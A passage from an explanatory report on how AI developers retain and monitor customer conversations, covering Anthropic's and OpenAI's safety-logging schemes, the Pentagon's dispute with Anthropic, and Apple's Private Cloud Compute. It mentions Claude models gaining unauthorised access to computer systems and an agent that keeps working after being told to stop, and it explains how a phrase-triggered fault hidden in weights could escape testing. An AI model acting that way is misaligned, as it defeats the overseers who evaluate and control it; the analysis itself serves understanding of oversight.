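| Google Cloud, where Google runs the model | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The division follows Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which names each route's data processor, EU law's term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Microsoft's customers pay through their Azure accounts, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the data.

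In June, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that the stored data would stay in their AWS environment, but AWS told them that it "will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and made them choose a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS later replaced that setting with "aws_review" and now says that Bedrock does not share content with model developers "today". That leaves open whether Anthropic received any in June. If it did, the period was short. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 has since returned.

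Anthropic's and Google's accounts of access through Google Cloud are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google Cloud, but Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic's detection software reads the logs within Google Cloud. Google says that it and the model developers run automated tools on the logs.

On the routes that Anthropic handles, the June rules let its staff read a conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using tools that blocked copying and export. The system recorded every access in a log that reviewers could not alter. These controls protect well against a curious employee, but they give a customer less assurance because Anthropic keeps the log. Eligible organisations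 can ask for their own access records.

Anthropic has since changed the exceptions to deletion. In June, it would keep content beyond 30 days if the content was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* now exempts anything its automated systems have flagged. This condition is looser because a program can flag a conversation without anyone deciding to investigate. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* put the limit for flagged content at two years.

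### Why checking one request at a time can fail

A safety classifier can check a request and allow or block it without any stored conversations, but both companies say this misses some serious misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from the company's own technicians, but the two together might be the start of an attack.

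Misuse of a stolen password can be hard to detect from individual requests. Suppose an employee in a bank's marketing department has used Claude for six months to write brochures, and one night someone uses her account to ask for help with network administration. Each request is ordinary, so software can detect the change only by comparing that night's requests with earlier ones. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI gives another example, an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

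The companies could try to find such patterns without keeping the text. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and a program could compare those over time. But a classifier's result covers only what its designers thought to look for. If the companies learn of a new form of misuse three weeks later, they can search stored conversations for it, but the old classifier results may contain no trace of it. This is a reasonable argument for storing content for a while, though it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period. Figures on how many attacks the companies found only through stored logs would strengthen the argument.

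Anthropic expected to lose business because of the rule. In an August risk report, it described the decision as one "we believe will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It said this risk was greater if competitors did not do the same, but that the logs were essential.

### The objections of banks and other regulated customers

The early complaints were mostly about Bedrock. Banks and hospitals had approved it partly because the model's developer never saw their prompts. Cloud security researcher Chris Farris wrote at Securosis that "The neutrality is gone" and that AWS had become a mere passthrough to Anthropic.

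A bank that lets another company handle its confidential data may have to amend contracts, tell its clients about the new supplier and review its legal basis for each use. US health organisations need a specific agreement with any company that handles patient records on their behalf, and an agreement with AWS might not cover Anthropic. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' stored data from Anthropic. AWS is also American, so the risk was not entirely new, but under zero data retention there had been no stored conversations to demand.

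AWS launched the new setting at the same time as the models, without warning customers' security teams. It recorded changes to the setting under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a bank's existing alarms could miss an employee switching it on. Administrators could block the setting throughout an organisation, but AWS explained how only in a subsection of its documentation.

Some organisations banned or limited use of the models. InfoQ (2026) quotes an anonymous practitioner whose client, "a big Dutch bank", barred Anthropic's models on Microsoft Foundry, where flagged content can leave Azure for review by Anthropic. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied the rule.

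Banks also objected to outsiders reading their content, however careful the outsiders were. Suppose a bank's lawyer asks Claude to check the draft contract for an unannounced merger. A reviewer at Anthropic who opened the conversation to clear a false alarm would learn about the merger. The bank already has staff with permission to know about it, and would want one of them to do the review.

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes security chiefs from the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on an alternative. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

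### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its answer first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A bank using it, for example, would send prompts and receive responses as usual. Each prompt and response would then go into encrypted storage that the bank controls, where OpenAI's software would read related conversations together to look for signs of misuse.

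If the software found something, OpenAI would learn only the category of activity and its severity. The bank would receive the full alert and could look up the conversations in its own records. OpenAI could still act against the account based on the category and severity alone. If the bank appealed, it could choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy of. In its documentation, OpenAI now calls a similar arrangement "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and does not let people review them unless the law requires it. For at least some requests, it keeps only flagged content and a sample of the rest, whereas Anthropic's rule covers everything.

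The documentation does not specify who holds the key to those logs. OpenAI offers a separate feature for customers' own keys, but describes it as covering "application state", the data that a function such as file storage needs to work. For more on the private logs, OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper, which it had promised for September. The technical details were not yet public when OpenAI previewed the system, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out.

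### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company was also moving its monitoring data to customer-owned infrastructure, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers, so the work must have started well before OpenAI's announcement, though competition may have affected the timing.

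A customer can choose any of the system's three parts: keeping the stored conversations in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypting them with its own key, and having fully automated review, in which no one at Anthropic reads anything. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of stolen passwords and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The software sends each flag to the customer, whose staff investigate.

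Anthropic doesn't charge customers for storing their conversations themselves, but their cloud providers charge them for storage and for each time software reads or writes the data. A court could also order a customer to keep these records, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025. The arrangement still suits large banks such as Wells Fargo, which welcomed it because "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

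A customer-managed key is an encryption key that the customer creates in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software must send a request to that account each time it needs to encrypt or decrypt something, and Anthropic says the customer can see every such request in its cloud provider's audit log. Anyone who stole the stored files without access to the key could not read them. The key offers no protection against software that the customer has authorised to use it, including the detector, which could not read the conversations without that authorisation.

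| | OpenAI, with the customer's storage | OpenAI, with its own storage | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | On infrastructure the customer controls | On OpenAI's infrastructure | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the key | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview | Customer, if it chooses |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
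| What leaves | Category and severity go to OpenAI | Category and severity go to OpenAI | Flags go to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
| Who provides the storage | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, which pays its cloud provider |

Anthropic does not say whether it receives a copy of each flag or a summary. Without either, it could not act against a customer that ignored the flags.

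Anthropic has been introducing the system in phases since autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary zero data retention for their internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend this exemption to their own business customers. Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock it lasts until 31 December 2026, after which storage of up to 30 days resumes, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS still describes the option for customers to use their own storage and keys as planned.

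This interim arrangement is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's argument for the rule. The company considered 30 days of logs essential in August, but in September it exempted some of its largest customers for months. The classifiers that check individual requests still run, and a bank's employees are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public. But a thief with an employee's password would be using one of those internal applications, so the exemption would cover the thief's requests too.

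### What "zero" leaves out

Zero data retention has always had exceptions. API customers need OpenAI's approval to keep their prompts and answers out of its usual 30-day logs.

The exclusion then depends on which part of the API the customer uses. OpenAI's documentation lists 28 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send different types of request. Of these, 13 are eligible for zero data retention. The other 15 include those for uploading files, fine-tuning a model and processing requests in batches. OpenAI does not store the account holders' questions that the bank in the earlier example sends to the main endpoint. But if the bank's programmers upload a folder of complaint letters for the assistant to search, OpenAI keeps the letters until someone deletes them, even though the bank has zero data retention.

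Eligible endpoints also store some data temporarily. To avoid processing the same long prompt repeatedly, OpenAI can compute numbers from it and keep them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. When a request runs in the background, OpenAI keeps the answer on disk for about ten minutes so the customer's program can collect it. It keeps spoken answers for an hour.

OpenAI's promise doesn't cover data sent to outside tools. If the bank's assistant uses another company's service to check exchange rates, whatever it sends to that service is subject to that company's retention policy.

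OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse. If its software detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for a person to examine, whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material. The software therefore inspects images even under zero data retention, and a false match could lead to a reviewer seeing a customer's image.

The largest exception is that OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice in advance. The customer's content then goes into the encrypted logs that only software reads. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let its staff read whatever the classifiers flag as a possible violation. A customer can therefore have zero data retention for one OpenAI model and not for another. Anthropic made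 a similar change for all its customers in June.

Different rules apply to a customer that reaches OpenAI's models through another company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that a customer's approval from OpenAI does not carry over to Google's service. By default, Google keeps prompts to OpenAI's leading models and their answers for up to 30 days in storage it owns in the United States, and OpenAI has to approve any exemption. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. The records a European bank leaves when it uses a model could therefore depend on whether it goes through OpenAI, Google or AWS.

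Google uses "zero retention" more loosely still for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment, and customer-managed keys do not cover these logs. For customers with a negotiated contract, Google says this meets zero-retention standards because its staff do not read the logs.

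### What the developer loses

Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem when misuse is rare. Suppose ten accounts in a million are attacking someone, and a detector catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. A reviewer who can read the conversations could sort many of these flags quickly, but a developer that sees only "cyber, high severity" has to choose between cutting off innocent customers and ignoring an attack.

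The customer is often the better reviewer. A bank knows whether an employee who asked about security weaknesses works on its security team, and it can ask her about it, while Anthropic's reviewer would have had to guess from the text. The arrangement works badly if a criminal group sets up a company and obtains access, because the group would receive the flags about its own activity. Both developers decide who is eligible, which should exclude most such customers.

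OpenAI's right to read flagged content in severe cases partly fills this gap, but OpenAI must notify the customer first. A bank could keep that notice from a rogue employee, but a front company would learn that OpenAI was about to start reading its content.

Misuse that involves several customers is harder to detect. Each company's conversations are in its own storage under its own key, so its investigators can see only their share. OpenAI could compare the signals it receives from different customers, but the category and severity in those signals give it little to match. A human investigator would look for the same target or the same piece of code, and those details stay with the customers.

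The developer also learns less about its own model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. If such an incident happened at a customer with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, engineers would have to ask the customer for the transcript to learn what the user had asked, what the model did at each step and where it went wrong. The customer might well agree, but it might also prefer to keep its agent's actions private. The engineers who looked for Claude's faults in 2025 had a similar problem, because they had too few bad answers to examine.

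These losses seem acceptable for a large bank, which has its own investigators and regulators. They are harder to accept for a small company that sells a coding tool to thousands of strangers and has nobody to read the flags at night. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that Google Cloud customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs, but investigating those logs takes more work than keeping them.

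### Whether anyone can check the detector

Customers can check some of what the companies promise. On Bedrock, a bank can look up in AWS which retention setting each model requires and which one is in force, and it can block employees from choosing any setting except "none". Google displays a banner when zero data retention is active for one of OpenAI's models. These records prove only how the bank configured the service, not that the service followed those settings.

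The log of a customer-managed key is better evidence, because the customer's own cloud provider writes it. If Anthropic's software normally used a bank's key a few thousand times a day and one night used it two million times, the bank would know that something had read far more than usual. But the log would look the same whether the software was searching for cyberattacks or for news of mergers, and the key doesn't control what happens to a conversation after the software decrypts it.

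It is equally hard for a customer to verify that the signal stays narrow. A severity rating can reveal very little about a conversation, but that depends on the list of categories. If a developer added a category for conversations about a named company, even a yes or no would be valuable to a trader. Nothing suggests that either developer has done this, and both would risk their business if a customer found out. But the customer probably wouldn't find out, because the developer writes the detector and can change it.

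Even when conversations are stored with the customer, the developer still receives them. If OpenAI runs a model on its own machines, the prompt has to reach those machines in readable form before the model can answer. Zero data retention has always depended on the developer not copying the prompt there. The new systems add a second program that reads the text, and the customer has to trust that program too.

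Hardware attestation, which Apple uses on the servers for some of its AI services, could provide stronger evidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that encryption and attestation can give guarantees that outsiders can audit, which a written policy alone cannot. Sai Deep Tetali, who wrote it, leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

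An attestation would also mean little to a bank that had never examined the attested software. The developers have good reason not to publish their detectors, since attackers would study them. An independent auditor could inspect the code in confidence and publish a fingerprint of the version it approved, which the bank could compare with the fingerprint in the server's signed statement. The auditor would have to repeat this for every update, and a detector meant to catch new kinds of attack may need weekly updates.

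## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. A bank, by contrast, still sends its prompts to machines that a developer or cloud company runs, even if it keeps its own logs under its own key. Anthropic supplies the Department with the model's weights and has said under oath that it cannot then monitor the model, change it or switch it off. In March 2026 the Department nevertheless declared Anthropic's products a risk to national security, partly because of the company's power over Claude. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts and won in one but lost in the other.

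### From Anthropic to the military user

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security work. Anthropic trains the weights and delivers them to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies host the weights in systems that meet the government's security requirements. Contractors such as Palantir, a data-analysis company, build the model into their own products for military staff.

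The contractors that run these platforms accept Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what people may do with the model and lets the company agree different terms with some government customers. By January 2026 the Department's terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack and launch the weapon.

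For about two years the Department treated these prohibitions as ordinary contract terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### Three kinds of restriction

Anthropic restricts the use of Claude in three ways, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It builds the first kind into the weights by training Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a document of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom.

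The Northern District of California also counts three layers of protection, starting with training. The other two are safeguards that monitor requests as they arrive, and the usage policy. They work differently on the Department's systems:

| Restriction | Where it is | On the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the weights | Anthropic can change it only by supplying a new model |
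| Monitoring safeguards | In software around the model | The software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | In the contract | Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

If an analyst asked Claude to search the phone records of a million Americans and list everyone who went to a protest, its training might lead it to refuse. On Anthropic's commercial service, a safeguard might also detect and block the request. On the Department's network, the safeguard could only record a high score. If Claude complied, the analyst would probably have broken the contract, but Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

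### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

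The two sides said similar things about the uses themselves. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He added that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But it also did not want a supplier to decide what it could do.

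Anthropic thought the law allowed too much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. If an agency could lawfully buy location data on millions of people, for instance, a model could combine it with other records and describe each person's habits. A promise to act lawfully would not prevent that. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used safely.

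The Department's best argument concerned exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. If that was the proposal, a military would understandably reject it, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to return a call.

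On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would let the Department exclude it from contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

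Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk on 3 March. A few days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all Department systems within 180 days.

### The running copy and the next version

Michael gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

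Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Ramasamy said that once the Department has a model, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy or read the prompts people send to it. The copy also does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely.

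The Department and the cloud companies test each new model before the Department approves it. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it does respond to the Department's feedback.

The government did not dispute this evidence, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told the court that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They were worried that the company would change the model's behaviour in advance, without telling the Department, to suit its own moral and political views.

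Both accounts of control can be true, because one describes the copy the Department already runs and the other the version Anthropic has not yet delivered.

| | Copy in use | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The Department, its contractors and their cloud hosts | Anthropic, until delivery |
| Who can change the weights | Anthropic cannot | Anthropic, through training |
| Who can change the prompts | The Department and its contractors | The Department and its contractors, once it is in use |
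| Who decides whether it runs | The Department | The Department, after testing |
| What Anthropic can see | No prompts or risk scores | Whatever feedback the Department gives after testing |

Testing protects the Department well against obvious changes to a model, but much less against rare or hidden faults. If Anthropic trained a new model to refuse to choose targets, evaluators would notice as soon as they gave it a targeting exercise. But if a model misbehaved on one request in 10,000, evaluators who tried 1,000 requests would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault at all. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by having the model misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular phrase.

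The Department offered no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned anything of the kind. Michael mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, but the government did not say the audit had found any wrongdoing. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Another developer could hide a fault in its weights just as easily, so the government's argument depended on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors.

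If the Department distrusted the next version, it could keep the old one. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude fits this later argument better than the original one. Leaving a model in place for six months would be reasonable if the danger came only with the next delivery, but strange if its maker could turn it off during a battle.

The Department can refuse updates only for a while, because competitors and adversaries get better models. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit held that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic therefore had some power over the Department, even though it couldn't alter the copy the Department was running. It could decide which tasks the next model would refuse, or whether to sell one at all.

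### Two rulings under two laws

The Department used two procurement laws at once, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
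| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Department acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
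| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the decision | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Exclusion stands |

Lin concluded that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert acts such as hacking. She reasoned that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms, even if it is stubborn and asks awkward questions. The law also requires serious consideration of milder measures, and she found that Hegseth had not given it. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the Department's rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence.

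Lin found the national security argument hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour. In February, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after the formal finding, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a new contract: "I think we are very close here". The government was also discussing uses for Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports.

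Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide, because the government conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin's ruling left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

The D.C. Circuit applied a law with a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with or without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

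As evidence, the majority noted that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. The California record describes one such case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case shows that trained restrictions can hinder government users, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored to government work.

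The two prohibitions at the centre of the dispute were also contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The majority's argument is therefore stronger if Anthropic had also trained Claude Gov to refuse the prohibited uses, or might do so in a later version.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of taking the milder step of examining how each main contractor used Claude. It also excused the late notice because it saw no sign that an earlier reply from Anthropic would have helped. The Department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, and Anthropic's reply had not changed the decision.

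Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she took the word to mean deliberate subversion by deception. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

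The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about why the Department acted. Lin relied on Michael's statement that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit thought the refused contract term fully explained the decision. But the government had told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract said. If it did, accepting the term would not have removed the risk, and the D.C. Circuit's explanation is less convincing.

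The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued, as summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is true, and a careful buyer would plan for it, but many suppliers of modern software have the same ability. If that alone were enough, the Department could exclude almost any of them, and the law's requirement of a finding of risk would mean very little.

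On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

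The government has also appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, which suspended the measures challenged in her court. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The cost of replacing Claude

Users lost GPT-4o because OpenAI no longer wanted to run it, whereas Claude's government users faced losing access because of a decision by their own leaders, even though Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the model. Some civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's announcement on 27 February. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and an internal message at the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

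Replacing a model takes much longer than blocking one. Suppose a contractor has built a tool that reads aircraft maintenance reports and lists the parts most likely to fail. Its engineers have written 40 prompts for Claude, refining the wording until the answers were reliable and in a format the rest of the software could read. Another model may interpret the same prompts differently, miss a detail or put the part number in the wrong place.

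The engineers would have to test every prompt again. With 100 test reports for each prompt and three minutes to judge each answer, one round would take 200 hours. They would then rewrite the prompts that had failed and repeat those tests. The Department would also have to test and approve the new model. The mechanics who use the tool might have known, for example, that Claude often confused two similar pumps, and they would need to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

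Neither court put a figure on this work, and contractors described it only in general terms. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

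Contractors also had trouble working out what they had to replace. Some had used Claude to produce work that was now part of their products, and the associations said there was no clear guidance on what to do with it. For example, if a programmer had used Claude to write part of a radar display, the code would run without the model, but the contractor might not know which parts Claude had written or whether the ban covered them.

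The court cases made planning harder. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law. The court accepted that Anthropic might suffer serious financial losses, but did not want to force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A contractor that began replacing Claude in March might have wondered in April whether it had moved too soon, but waiting until late September would have lost it six months.

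It is unclear how quickly the Department itself moved. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that after the finding the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

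Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. An orderly change would still have been expensive, but contractors could have tested the new model while the old one was still running. This overlap was technically possible because Anthropic cannot shut down a copy that the Department holds.

### What isolation takes from the developer

Anthropic requires logs of its strongest commercial models, but on the Department's systems it receives neither the conversations nor the risk scores that its own software assigns to them. The Department would have to look for stolen accounts and other misuse by itself.

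Isolation also makes faults harder to find than they were on Anthropic's own servers in 2025. The Department or a contractor would have to notice the fault, conclude that the model caused it and tell Anthropic. The prompt that led to the bad answer might be classified. Anthropic is cleared for classified work, so the Department could presumably show the prompt to cleared Anthropic employees, but it would have to choose to do so.

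Ramasamy said that, apart from the dispute over the restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That is some evidence that the model worked well, but it would be stronger if Anthropic could also see failures that users didn't report.

The two prohibited uses are harder still to check, because a user who breaks the rules has a reason to hide it. Anthropic would have to learn of a violation from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. The Department says an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the model's use in an operation. Anthropic has suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

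Michael gave the episode as one reason for the finding. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that it had "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". It is unclear from the record what the executive asked or why. But another AI company might conclude that it could lose its contract just for asking a contractor how the military uses its model.

A developer that cannot monitor its customer can train a restriction into the model's weights, and the restriction will apply wherever that copy runs. Training is a crude way to enforce a contract because the model receives only the prompt. If a user asks it to sort a list of phone numbers, it cannot determine whether the list comes from a lawful investigation of one gang or from the surveillance of a whole city. It may refuse to help with the investigation and agree to help with the surveillance. After the D.C.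 Circuit's ruling, training in a restriction also gives the Department a reason to exclude the developer.

An independent inspector with a security clearance could check how the Department uses Claude instead. The risk scores already exist on the Department's side, so the inspector could examine the prompts with the highest scores and tell Anthropic only whether the Department had kept to the terms. The contract would have to define "mass surveillance" precisely enough for the inspector to apply it. The Department would also have to give the inspector access, but it objected to Anthropic's terms because it did not want anyone outside the government to judge its operations.

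## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the models it gets from Google

Anthropic gave sworn statements to support its claim that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Apple makes a similar claim about its AI servers, but it designed them so that a user's phone can check part of the claim before sending anything. The system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), runs Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, when a request is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple announced PCC in 2024 for servers in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, to run the most capable of five models it had built with Google's help.

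### What a server keeps

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a server that can read a request while processing it but should keep nothing afterwards. Apple's staff should have no way to see the request, even during processing. End-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company that carries them, would not work here because the model has to process each request unencrypted.

The program that runs the model deletes each request after answering it. The server encrypts its working disk with a random key that the hardware replaces at every restart, so anything the software wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server remotely or inspect running programs. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only records in a form Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine.

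Apple gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and accidentally copies users' data. Most cloud companies have rules against this, but on a PCC server the administrator should have no way to make the copy.

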